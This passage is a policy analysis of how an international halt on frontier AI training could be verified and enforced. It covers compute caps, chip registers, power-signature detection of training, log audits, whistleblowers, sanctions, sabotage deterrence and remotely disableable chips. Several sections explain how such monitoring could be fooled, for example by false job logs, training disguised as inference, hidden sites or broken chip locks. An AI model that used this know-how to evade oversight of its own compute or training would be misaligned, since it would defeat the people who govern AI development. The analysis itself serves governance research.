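The limit for existing models is lower because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Nobody can take back a model once its developer has published it, but inspectors could try to stop people from improving it much.

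A developer whose training run needs approval would have to show inspectors all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques on an agreed list. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would affect few hobbyists. Sixteen of these chips would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

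*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares other proposals, including three with higher caps of 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. A higher cap would be easier to enforce. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours but would need more than three years to reach 10^27. Satellites can usually find a site that large, so inspectors would have a fair chance of stopping a run before it exceeded a 10^27 cap. But that cap would also allow training runs a thousand times larger than a 10^24 cap would. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model.

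### Finding and counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that three companies make nearly all the specialised memory that AI chips need, and that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Under the MIRI draft, any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also agree to limit yearly production, so the response window would shrink more slowly.

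For chips already sold, governments would first collect declarations from the owners and check them against the sales records of chip and server makers. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips, check serial numbers and install cameras. After that, each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had seen them destroyed. Scher and Thiergart judged that countries could begin physical inspections immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

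How well this works depends mostly on the size of the site. The table combines the MIRI draft's figures with Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what someone could see from outside.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | What gives the site away | MIRI's target for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very large buildings and power lines | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of that size | Day 1 |
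| 1,000 | 12 days | Little, as hospitals and hotels have similar cooling | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Almost nothing | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Almost nothing | Year 2 |

The treaty text gives countries only 120 days to declare every group of more than 16, but the two years in the table are probably more realistic for the smallest groups.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study, in which a satellite image classifier found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load, so an inspector would still have to look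 inside a site to identify it.

Owners could probably declare most of the world's AI chips quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Public sources give locations for only about 15 per cent of the chips, although Epoch was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for. Those chips are probably spread among many owners, but a million is a rough upper limit on the number at the largest secret site.

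Smuggling is a large source of error. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Most of these chips probably do ordinary commercial work, but their owners have a reason not to declare them. The MIRI draft suggests that governments could buy the chips or pay owners to move them into monitored buildings. An amnesty would probably also be necessary.

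Military chips are also hard to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power from what its companies and agencies seem to use. Its least confident estimate, 45,000 H100-equivalents, is for a category that includes government surveillance and military-adjacent work, because military use of AI "leaves essentially no public trace".

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips still matter even though sales double every nine months, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips and not on their shrinking share of the total. That seems right, since a secret project needs only enough chips for itself. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government was actively hiding it.

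### Telling training from service

Once inspectors have found the chips, they must distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. The same chips can do both. But chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while a model answering questions in text sends out little more than the answers.

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on communication between chips especially promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the cabling with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. But slow connections would interfere with services that handle images or video, and new training methods might need less communication, which would weaken the limits.

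Operators that kept their fast connections would have to account for how they used their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log each job's chip-hours and details such as the type of work, the user and the model. Inspectors could then rerun a random sample of the logged jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results matched. They would need to explain only enough chip-hours that the rest would be too few for a forbidden training run.

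Suppose the operator of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents uses false log entries to hide a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The run takes up about 13 per cent of the site's chip-hours over three months. If rerunning a sample always exposes a false entry, 22 random samples give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of catching the run. A run that barely exceeds the 10^24 cap takes up 0.13 per cent of the chip-hours, and inspectors need about 2,300 samples for the same chance of catching it. Larger violations, which are also more dangerous, are therefore much easier to catch at a declared site.

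Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit the error in such accounts to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough for pacing. But if that error meant 6 per cent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site could be doing something else, those 6,000 chips would reach the MIRI cap in about two days.

Measuring a chip's power use reveals much less about a company's secrets than reading the company's logs does. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five-second recordings, their program separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. They also tried four ways of making training look like inference. For three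 of the four, an improved detector still caught at least 99 per cent of the training.

A 3 per cent error rate is a problem at large sites. If 3 per cent of honest readings came out wrong, a site with 10,000 chips would set off 300 false alarms each time inspectors checked every chip. Repeating the measurements removes random errors, but a permitted model that happens to resemble training will resemble it in every measurement.

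Scher and Thiergart suggest one solution, in which an inspector reviews the code for a permitted job while recording the chip's power use, and later readings must stay close to that recording. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines how to check an owner's declared workload against the current a chip draws, including cases where training is hidden inside work declared as serving users. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies whether one meter could recognise training from a whole data centre's electricity use. This would be far cheaper than a sensor on every chip, but the study used simulated data.

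Cryptography might eventually let an operator prove what its chips did without revealing how. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system for proving that a particular model produced a given answer. Such proofs could confirm that a company was serving only approved models, but they would not cover chips that gave no answers, so inspectors would still need to account for every chip.

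| Method | What it can establish | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Declared chips are present and have not moved | Usable now |
| Switching chips off | Nobody is training on them | Usable now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips can't take part efficiently in a large training run | Existing technology with small changes |
| Power measurements | What kind of work a chip is doing | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
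| Rerunning logged jobs | The operator's log is true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Cryptographic proofs | Which model gave an answer | Research |
| Secure monitoring built into chips | Location and use, without visits | Years away |

The methods in the last row have been slow to improve. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure location tracking on chips was at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected secure monitoring on chips to take another two to five years. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the engineers working on verification as a small group, so more money and staff might speed up the work.

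Until verification tools are ready, a halt would be expensive. The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The blogger David (in Somerville) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, so they would do more to reduce the cost of a halt than to make it verifiable.

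Some researchers want to focus on proving that chips do only inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting all the effort into this approach. Such checks could support a complete pause on training, but an agreement that allowed some training would need inspectors to verify the size of each run. The MIRI draft would need this because it permits training under supervision up to a cap.

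### Checking what researchers do

Even if inspectors knew what every large data centre was doing, researchers could still find ways to train stronger models with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments might check a ban on such work. It cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models. Eight is half the number at which the MIRI draft requires registration, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all groups of chips this small.

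However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers usually need more chips to find out which are worth using. This gives inspectors a second chance to catch a secret discovery, because whoever made it would probably want to use it at a large, monitored site. Inspectors there would review the code for techniques that were not on the approved list. Scher considers this review one of the most valuable checks, although it can't stop someone from using the discovery at a hidden site.

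His catalogue contains 28 methods, a few of which are really ways to prevent violations. They fall into four groups.

| Target | Examples |
|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Known AI organisations | Resident auditors, automated code review, signed statements by staff |
| Declared chips | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what users ask models to do |
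| Spread of dangerous tools | Protection of model weights, algorithms and training data |

Some of these methods have worked in other fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An American programme for reporting financial crimes offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Others, such as lie detectors, are doubtful. Scher includes them but notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening staff.

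The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies employed about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher puts the wider pool of relevant researchers in the tens of thousands. Most of them would obey the law. He guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

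Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret projects. The MIRI draft would protect informants from retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that silenced them, and offer asylum to them and their families. But the Soviet Union kept the scale of its biological weapons programme secret for about fifteen years, despite the programme's huge staff. An AI project might need only a few hundred people, though a larger share of them might report it if they feared that it would kill them too.

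All this assumes that people do the research, but Scher expects AI systems to do much of it by the time an agreement takes effect. AI systems are easier to copy and harder to find than scientists. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model, but few experts who might reveal it. One advantage is that people would object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers.

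Inspectors would have to check both whether anyone is training new models and what people ask existing ones to do, because running existing models might now speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do this, but METR has found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. AI companies already screen users' requests for dangerous uses, but Scher thinks it would be very difficult for them to prove to outsiders that the screening covers everything.

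Inspectors would also need to know exactly what research was forbidden, which Scher leaves open. A ban on all new training would be fairly easy to check, but most realistic definitions would require someone to judge whether an experiment was likely to make general AI stronger. Researchers would sometimes misjudge this in good faith, so anyone who broke the rule deliberately could claim to have made the same mistake.

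### Adding up weak signals

No single method is likely to expose a well-hidden site, but several weak ones together may. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any year a whistleblower has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a secret data centre, chip sales records 20 per cent, intelligence agencies 25 per cent, satellites 15 per cent and electricity records 10 per cent. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

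0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.37

The chance of exposure is 63 per cent in one year and 87 per cent in two. With a 12-month response window, the chance is well above the 32 per cent needed to deter cheating in Gan's example. With a six-month window, it falls to 39 per cent, which still deters cheating in that example but would leave most governments nervous.

It matters that the detection methods are independent, because adding one helps only if it can find sites the others miss. Suppose half of all secret sites are so well protected that none of the five methods can find them, while each method is twice as likely to find the rest. Each method's average chance of success stays the same, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 63 to 45 per cent, and reaches only 49 per cent after two years. A site inside a closed military base might be like this, since the same guards and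 secrecy laws would keep out inspectors, silence staff and hide the electricity bills. Inspectors should therefore prefer methods that fail for different reasons, such as satellites, which don't rely on anyone talking, and whistleblowers, who can expose a site of any size.

False alarms add up in the same way. Suppose each method has a 5 per cent chance per year of flagging an innocent factory. Inspectors using five methods would then suspect about 226 of every 1,000 innocent factories a year. If they acted only when at least two methods agreed, they would suspect about 23, but their chance of finding the real site would fall from 63 to 22 per cent, below what Gan's example requires.

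The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, in each country per year. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Twenty is far more than either superpower proposed in the 1963 test-ban dispute, which *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses to introduce its warnings about AI.

A more serious weakness is that the agreement's council, whose initial members are the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet veto weakened the Biological Weapons Convention in the same way. The country under inspection must also accept the inspectors. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but a government that was complying might also refuse inspectors to protect a military secret.

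The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no country has ever requested one. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. This would be an improvement, as long as the government could not dismiss the judge to avoid a search.

### What inspection would cost

AI companies' most valuable secrets are their training methods and their model weights, the numbers that training produces. Scher and Thiergart suggest that in a tense world, this information could be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons. The MIRI draft would forbid inspectors to remove data or storage devices from a training site, and would require a record of what they looked at. But a foreign inspector who had read the code could still remember a useful idea.

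It would be safer if an automated system checked the code and reported only whether it complied, so that people didn't have to read it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. But most of the methods that would reveal the least aren't ready. A halt that began soon would have to rely on people inside the buildings, which would make companies and governments resist it more strongly.

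Military secrecy is harder to protect, because a register of every large group of chips would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in having chips in a few known places, because they are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. A defence ministry that relied on those chips would see that as a danger, and Coe and Vaynman think this kind of exposure prevents many arms agreements. The MIRI draft would therefore allow sensitive sites fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks, although a rival would be most suspicious of those sites.

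Researchers would lose the most privacy. Governments might track their jobs, question them about their work and install monitoring software on their computers. Scher warns that without safeguards, governments could use some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He proposes that officials from a researcher's own country could sit in on interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors, but this would do little to protect researchers from their own governments.

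Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, but argue that a race to superintelligence could concentrate power far more. That is a good reply if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a halt. If it isn't, researchers would give up their privacy for much less benefit. Governments could limit the harm by starting with protections for whistleblowers, which hardly intrude on anyone, and by using automated checks on code and chips before monitoring people.

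## Countries that stay out and parties that cheat

Inspectors can work only in countries that let them in. A country that never joined a halt could go on developing AI, and MIRI accepts that a single reckless project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint. Well before that, companies in member countries could move forbidden research abroad, researchers could follow the jobs, and firms that obeyed the rules could lose customers to firms that didn't. Some governments might then stay out just because others had.

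MIRI replies that a halt can work even if some countries stay out, as long as those that join control advanced chips, the factories that make them and the data centres that rent them out. Such a coalition could deny everyone else the means to build frontier AI and punish anyone who tried.

### Keeping chips from outsiders

Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. Members would also need permission to sell non-members other advanced chips, which the draft defines as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Manufacturers have used that technology since about 2011, so a country that stayed out could have trouble buying processors for ordinary phones and computers.

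The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips typically last only a few years, but a country could join, use the machines to build up a chip industry, and then leave. The United States and China would therefore both have to approve any sale of these machines, even to another member.

MIRI's proposal would also reward countries for joining. Members could use the coalition's data centres for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. To stop outsiders from hiring away experts, the coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer research. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

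All this could probably hold back most countries, but not China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, far more than it would need to exceed the draft's training cap. China also makes some of its own AI chips. Cutting off its supplies would slow it down but not keep it under the cap, so a coalition without China would be more like today's export controls than a halt. MIRI's reply therefore works for third countries once the United States and China have agreed to halt, and MIRI itself calls it vital that the countries with the most chips join.

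Smaller stocks of chips matter too, because the computing needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. A country outside the coalition with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, and many of the chips might have worn out by then. But if the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, a run started two years later could get the same result in about four months.

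A halt should slow that trend, since most of the researchers behind it would be in member countries. If worldwide research effort fell to a tenth of its present level and progress fell in proportion, a threefold saving would take ten years instead of one. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage.

Researchers in a non-member country could suddenly discover a much more efficient way to train AI, and the coalition might have little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for training about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. After a similar discovery, the coalition's technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the coalition would still have to stop the country that had made it.

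### From sanctions to air strikes

Denying supplies is the mildest response. It is also the most credible threat, because the United States already does it to China, a nuclear power. It works slowly, since the target keeps the chips it has, and it encourages the target to build its own chip industry.

The draft's next steps are trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. These are also slow. The UN first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran did not accept the main limits on it until 2015. North Korea came under UN sanctions after its first nuclear test in 2006 and kept building weapons. Governments have imposed sanctions on Russia, a nuclear power, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto UN measures against themselves. Cutting off trade with China or the United States would also greatly damage the countries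 that tried it. Sanctions carry less risk of war than the steps above them, but a secret project that needed only a year could be finished before they had any effect.

Sabotage can work faster, although the attackers may need years to prepare. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Yet MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that it probably hit only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a saved copy, so tampering would probably delay them without stopping them. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never halted it. The threat of sabotage is believable because nuclear powers already hack one another. But the victim might retaliate,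 or take the attack for the start of a war.

Military force works fastest, since missiles can destroy a data centre within hours. The draft's commentary mentions the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which had obstructed weapons inspectors, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which has them, has faced sanctions but no air strikes. These cases suggest that a small country would have to take the threat of bombing seriously, while a nuclear power could doubt it.

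Michael Mazarr, a RAND expert on deterrence, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understood the danger to be willing to order limited strikes. Perhaps they would, but the government under attack would also have to believe that the strikes were limited.

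The draft's terms are meant to make that easier to believe. An attacker would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not annex territory or overthrow a government. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. Before any strike, a country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

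If China or the United States were accused, however, it could block any finding against itself, just as it could block an inspection. The draft also lets any member act on credible evidence without the council's approval, subject to a review afterwards. In a dispute between the two, each would therefore decide for itself whether to attack, much as it would without a treaty.

### Deterrence by sabotage

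Some people think rivals could restrain each other in this way without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that countries have reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds. A country that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons, and a country that lost control of one would endanger everyone. A government that expects sabotage has less to gain by racing. Spies and military hackers already prepare such attacks, so deterrence could begin without negotiations, though Hendrycks and Khoja think it would be more stable with verification.

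Sabotage would also give a government another threat to make if, as in Gan's model of deterrence, it is too frightened of a race to credibly threaten to resume one. It could threaten to damage its rival's data centres without building more dangerous AI itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries may end up threatening sabotage by default. This would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it.

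Critics doubt that either side could see enough of the other's work to know when to act. The main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is AI research that runs entirely without people. MIRI objects that this is close to the last point at which anyone could react, and that companies will approach the line too gradually for a rival to tell when they have crossed it. Events since then support the second objection. AI now does part of the research at the leading companies while people still set the priorities, and officials in Beijing would find it hard to say when this became intolerable.

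Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a laboratory might automate its research without a foreign government noticing, whereas everyone would notice a power grid failure. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government could miss a real breakthrough or attack over ordinary work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries these risks, which is true, but a policy of striking early makes an attack over ordinary work more likely.

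A further objection, from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, is that a country may as well press on, because halting would mean giving up its AI programme and sabotage would take away no more than that. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions, which would justify harsher measures against it. This answer is reasonable, but it means that deterrence ultimately depends on those harsher measures. MIRI considers threats against targets beyond the AI project itself much more dangerous.

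The two camps also disagree about protecting AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that today's data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, and that securing them would slow developers down. They want countries to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals would take it as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if the projects did become resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only missiles would be left to deter them.

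Mazarr instead recommends dispersing and protecting data centres so that nobody gains by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also treats resilience as a source of stability. In Gan's model, the leader has more time to respond to a breakout if its secrets are better protected. Computer security that keeps out thieves would also keep out saboteurs, so a government can't fully pursue both kinds of deterrence.

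The gravest worry is war. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small and uneven steps, so that no single moment would justify an attack. He proposes that Washington and Beijing promise not to strike each other's AI projects. This might well reduce the risk of war, but both countries would keep developing AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think great powers will be tempted to attack in any case. In their view, an agreed series of escalating measures that starts with minor sabotage at least gives the other side a chance to back down.

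In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney reviews this debate and gives rough probabilities, assuming the United States is ahead. Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China expected this, there would be a 60 per cent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months, and if it did so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that the threat of sabotage slows AI by at least six months. The numbers are guesses, but a government with an alternative would be unwise to rely on a method with those odds.

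To improve the odds, MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. Rivals can see these from outside and would have more time to respond. The threat would then enforce something close to a cap on training, and both sides would have good reason to put the cap in writing so that neither crossed it by accident.

### Chips that rivals can switch off

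Stopping a rival's chips electronically might be safer than bombing them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The device could report what the chip had been doing, or block it from doing certain things.

One use is an operating licence, under which a chip would stop working unless a foreign government regularly renewed its permission. Each side could then shut down much of the other's computing power. Aarne and Petrie don't expect governments to do this often. The licence would mainly give a lagging country some leverage to make the leading country slow down or share its technology. They compare it to a less explosive form of MAIM. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches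 that let either side permanently disable the other's data centres.

Both countries would have to trust the device. One solution is to put two security processors in it, one from each side, and have it lock whenever their outputs differ. Each side could also build the protective case around the other's chips, since it would want that case to be hard to open. Inspectors would take apart some of the finished devices. If they examined one in every thousand at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered devices.

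Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that such devices could support. In a verification agreement, the chips only report, and other countries respond if the reports show a violation or stop arriving. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and nobody can change the rules without the signatures of all or most parties.

Sudden defection is easier under verification than under a ruleset. Under verification, a government could stop reporting and immediately turn all its chips to forbidden training. But its rival could do the same that day, so the first to leave would gain little. Under a ruleset, a government would first have to break the locks on its chips or manufacture new chips without them, which would probably take long enough for others to react.

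The ruleset fails worse if one side defeats it. If China secretly found a software flaw that unlocked all its chips at once, American chips would still be restricted, and China could refuse to sign any change to the rules. The United States would be held back while it looked for a way around the locks. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make a ruleset unacceptable to major powers.

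They use a small model to show why it matters how much the first to leave gains. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth V, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. Let p be the risk that a race ends in catastrophe, and f the chance that the first side to leave wins if there is no catastrophe. Staying is better if

V × (1 − p) × f < 1

The table shows how high f can be before leaving pays.

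| Value of winning (V) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | One-in-three risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% |

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that the risk is 10 per cent. The agreement then holds unless the first to leave has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Quick detection under verification might keep that chance close to 50 per cent, while a secret way around the locks could push it much higher. They conclude that verification would probably be more stable than locks. But if winning is worth three times as much as the agreement, with the same 10 per cent risk, both sides would rather race even if leaving first gave no advantage.

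The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably prefer being conquered by people to being destroyed by AI, which makes leaving more tempting than the table shows. They also assume, in preferring verification to locks, that no breakout could become decisive within hours. They consider such a fast breakout implausible at present, but if AI research sped up enough to make it plausible, a rival would have no time to respond, and locks would become the safer choice despite their flaws.

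If a halt began soon, the choice would be mostly theoretical, because secure monitoring on chips is still years away and the millions of chips already in use don't have it.

### Who could abuse the controls

Governments that enforced a halt could also use their enforcement powers to serve their own interests. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could at first amend the treaty by themselves, while other countries could only make recommendations. A member that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips, and it could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence. A small country could probably be forced to comply, but nobody could easily force the United States or China, so the halt would look to many other governments like a way for those two countries to keep their lead.

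At home, governments would gain new powers over companies and researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They cite American rules that classed encryption as a military item until 1996 as a precedent for restricting research. Those rules are also a warning, because they held back a technology that ordinary people now use to protect their bank accounts and private messages.

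Operating licences would be especially easy to misuse, because a government that controlled them could switch off a company's chips without the company's cooperation. By contrast, the US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 took effect only because Anthropic carried it out.

Aarne and Petrie propose putting the devices only in specialised AI chips, never in personal phones or computers, and always permitting small amounts of computing. They also suggest that a licence from any one of several major governments could be enough to keep a chip running, so that no single government could shut down a critic's chips. But the licences would then be useless against those major governments, since each could license its own secret project. Stopping a rival superpower would require giving somebody the power to switch off chips against their owner's will.

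Scher and colleagues argue here, as they do on surveillance, that a race would be worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They add that governments already conduct surveillance, control exports and inspect nuclear plants, and that narrow legal powers, shared control and openness could limit abuse.

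This answer is strongest for people who think developers will be able to control superintelligence. MIRI expects them to fail. If they do, the company's owners would never rule anyone, and the case for accepting these powers would depend on the risk of extinction.

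## What wears a halt down, and how it would end

Even if every country joined a halt and obeyed its rules, better methods would weaken a fixed training cap each year. Chips would accumulate, and voters might tire of waiting. The agreement would also need a way to end, which most proposals for a halt barely discuss.

### How a cap loses force

Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for any given capability to a third each year. After five years, a developer training at the cap could produce a model that would take 3^5 = 243 times as much computing today. The MIRI draft sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP, and Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the frontier models of 2025 used 10 to 100 times that much. At that rate, in about two to four years developers could match those models without exceeding the cap.

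Regulators could keep lowering the cap to compensate. After five years it would have to be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which the MIRI draft's oversight begins. Sixteen H100 chips, the most anyone could keep without declaring them, would finish a run of that size in three days. So a falling cap works only if inspectors track smaller and smaller groups of chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

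The other remedy is to slow the research itself. The table shows how many times more effective the computing power allowed under a fixed cap would be after five years, assuming that progress slows in proportion to cuts in research effort.

| Yearly gain at full speed | Research continues | Research at half speed | At a quarter | At a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 3-fold | 243 | 16 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
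| 10-fold | 100,000 | 316 | 18 | 3.2 |
| 20-fold | 3.2 million | 1,789 | 42 | 4.5 |

Halving research would be enough for a long halt only if methods had been improving slowly. Cutting research to a tenth would keep the cap useful for years even if methods had been improving very fast. Scher guesses that a ban could cut research that much, though automated researchers would make this much harder.

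### How fast methods are improving

The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and newer estimates are mostly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly and also gets about tenfold, but the individual comparisons range from 2 to 400, and its authors call the method quite unreliable.

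MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It puts the fall in the computing needed to match an existing model at 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one averages the results. MIRI expects about 20-fold for the following year. A reader objected in the comments that a few models, such as Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less.

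Catching up is also easier than moving ahead. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Ho mentions an early case in which the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the computing. During a halt, distillation could bring models trained under the cap towards the frozen frontier, but wouldn't by itself take them past it.

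Ho suspects that most of the progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a research ban that covered only algorithms would miss the main source of progress. Companies still serving customers would keep collecting data and could use their best models to generate more.

### Whether progress needs large experiments

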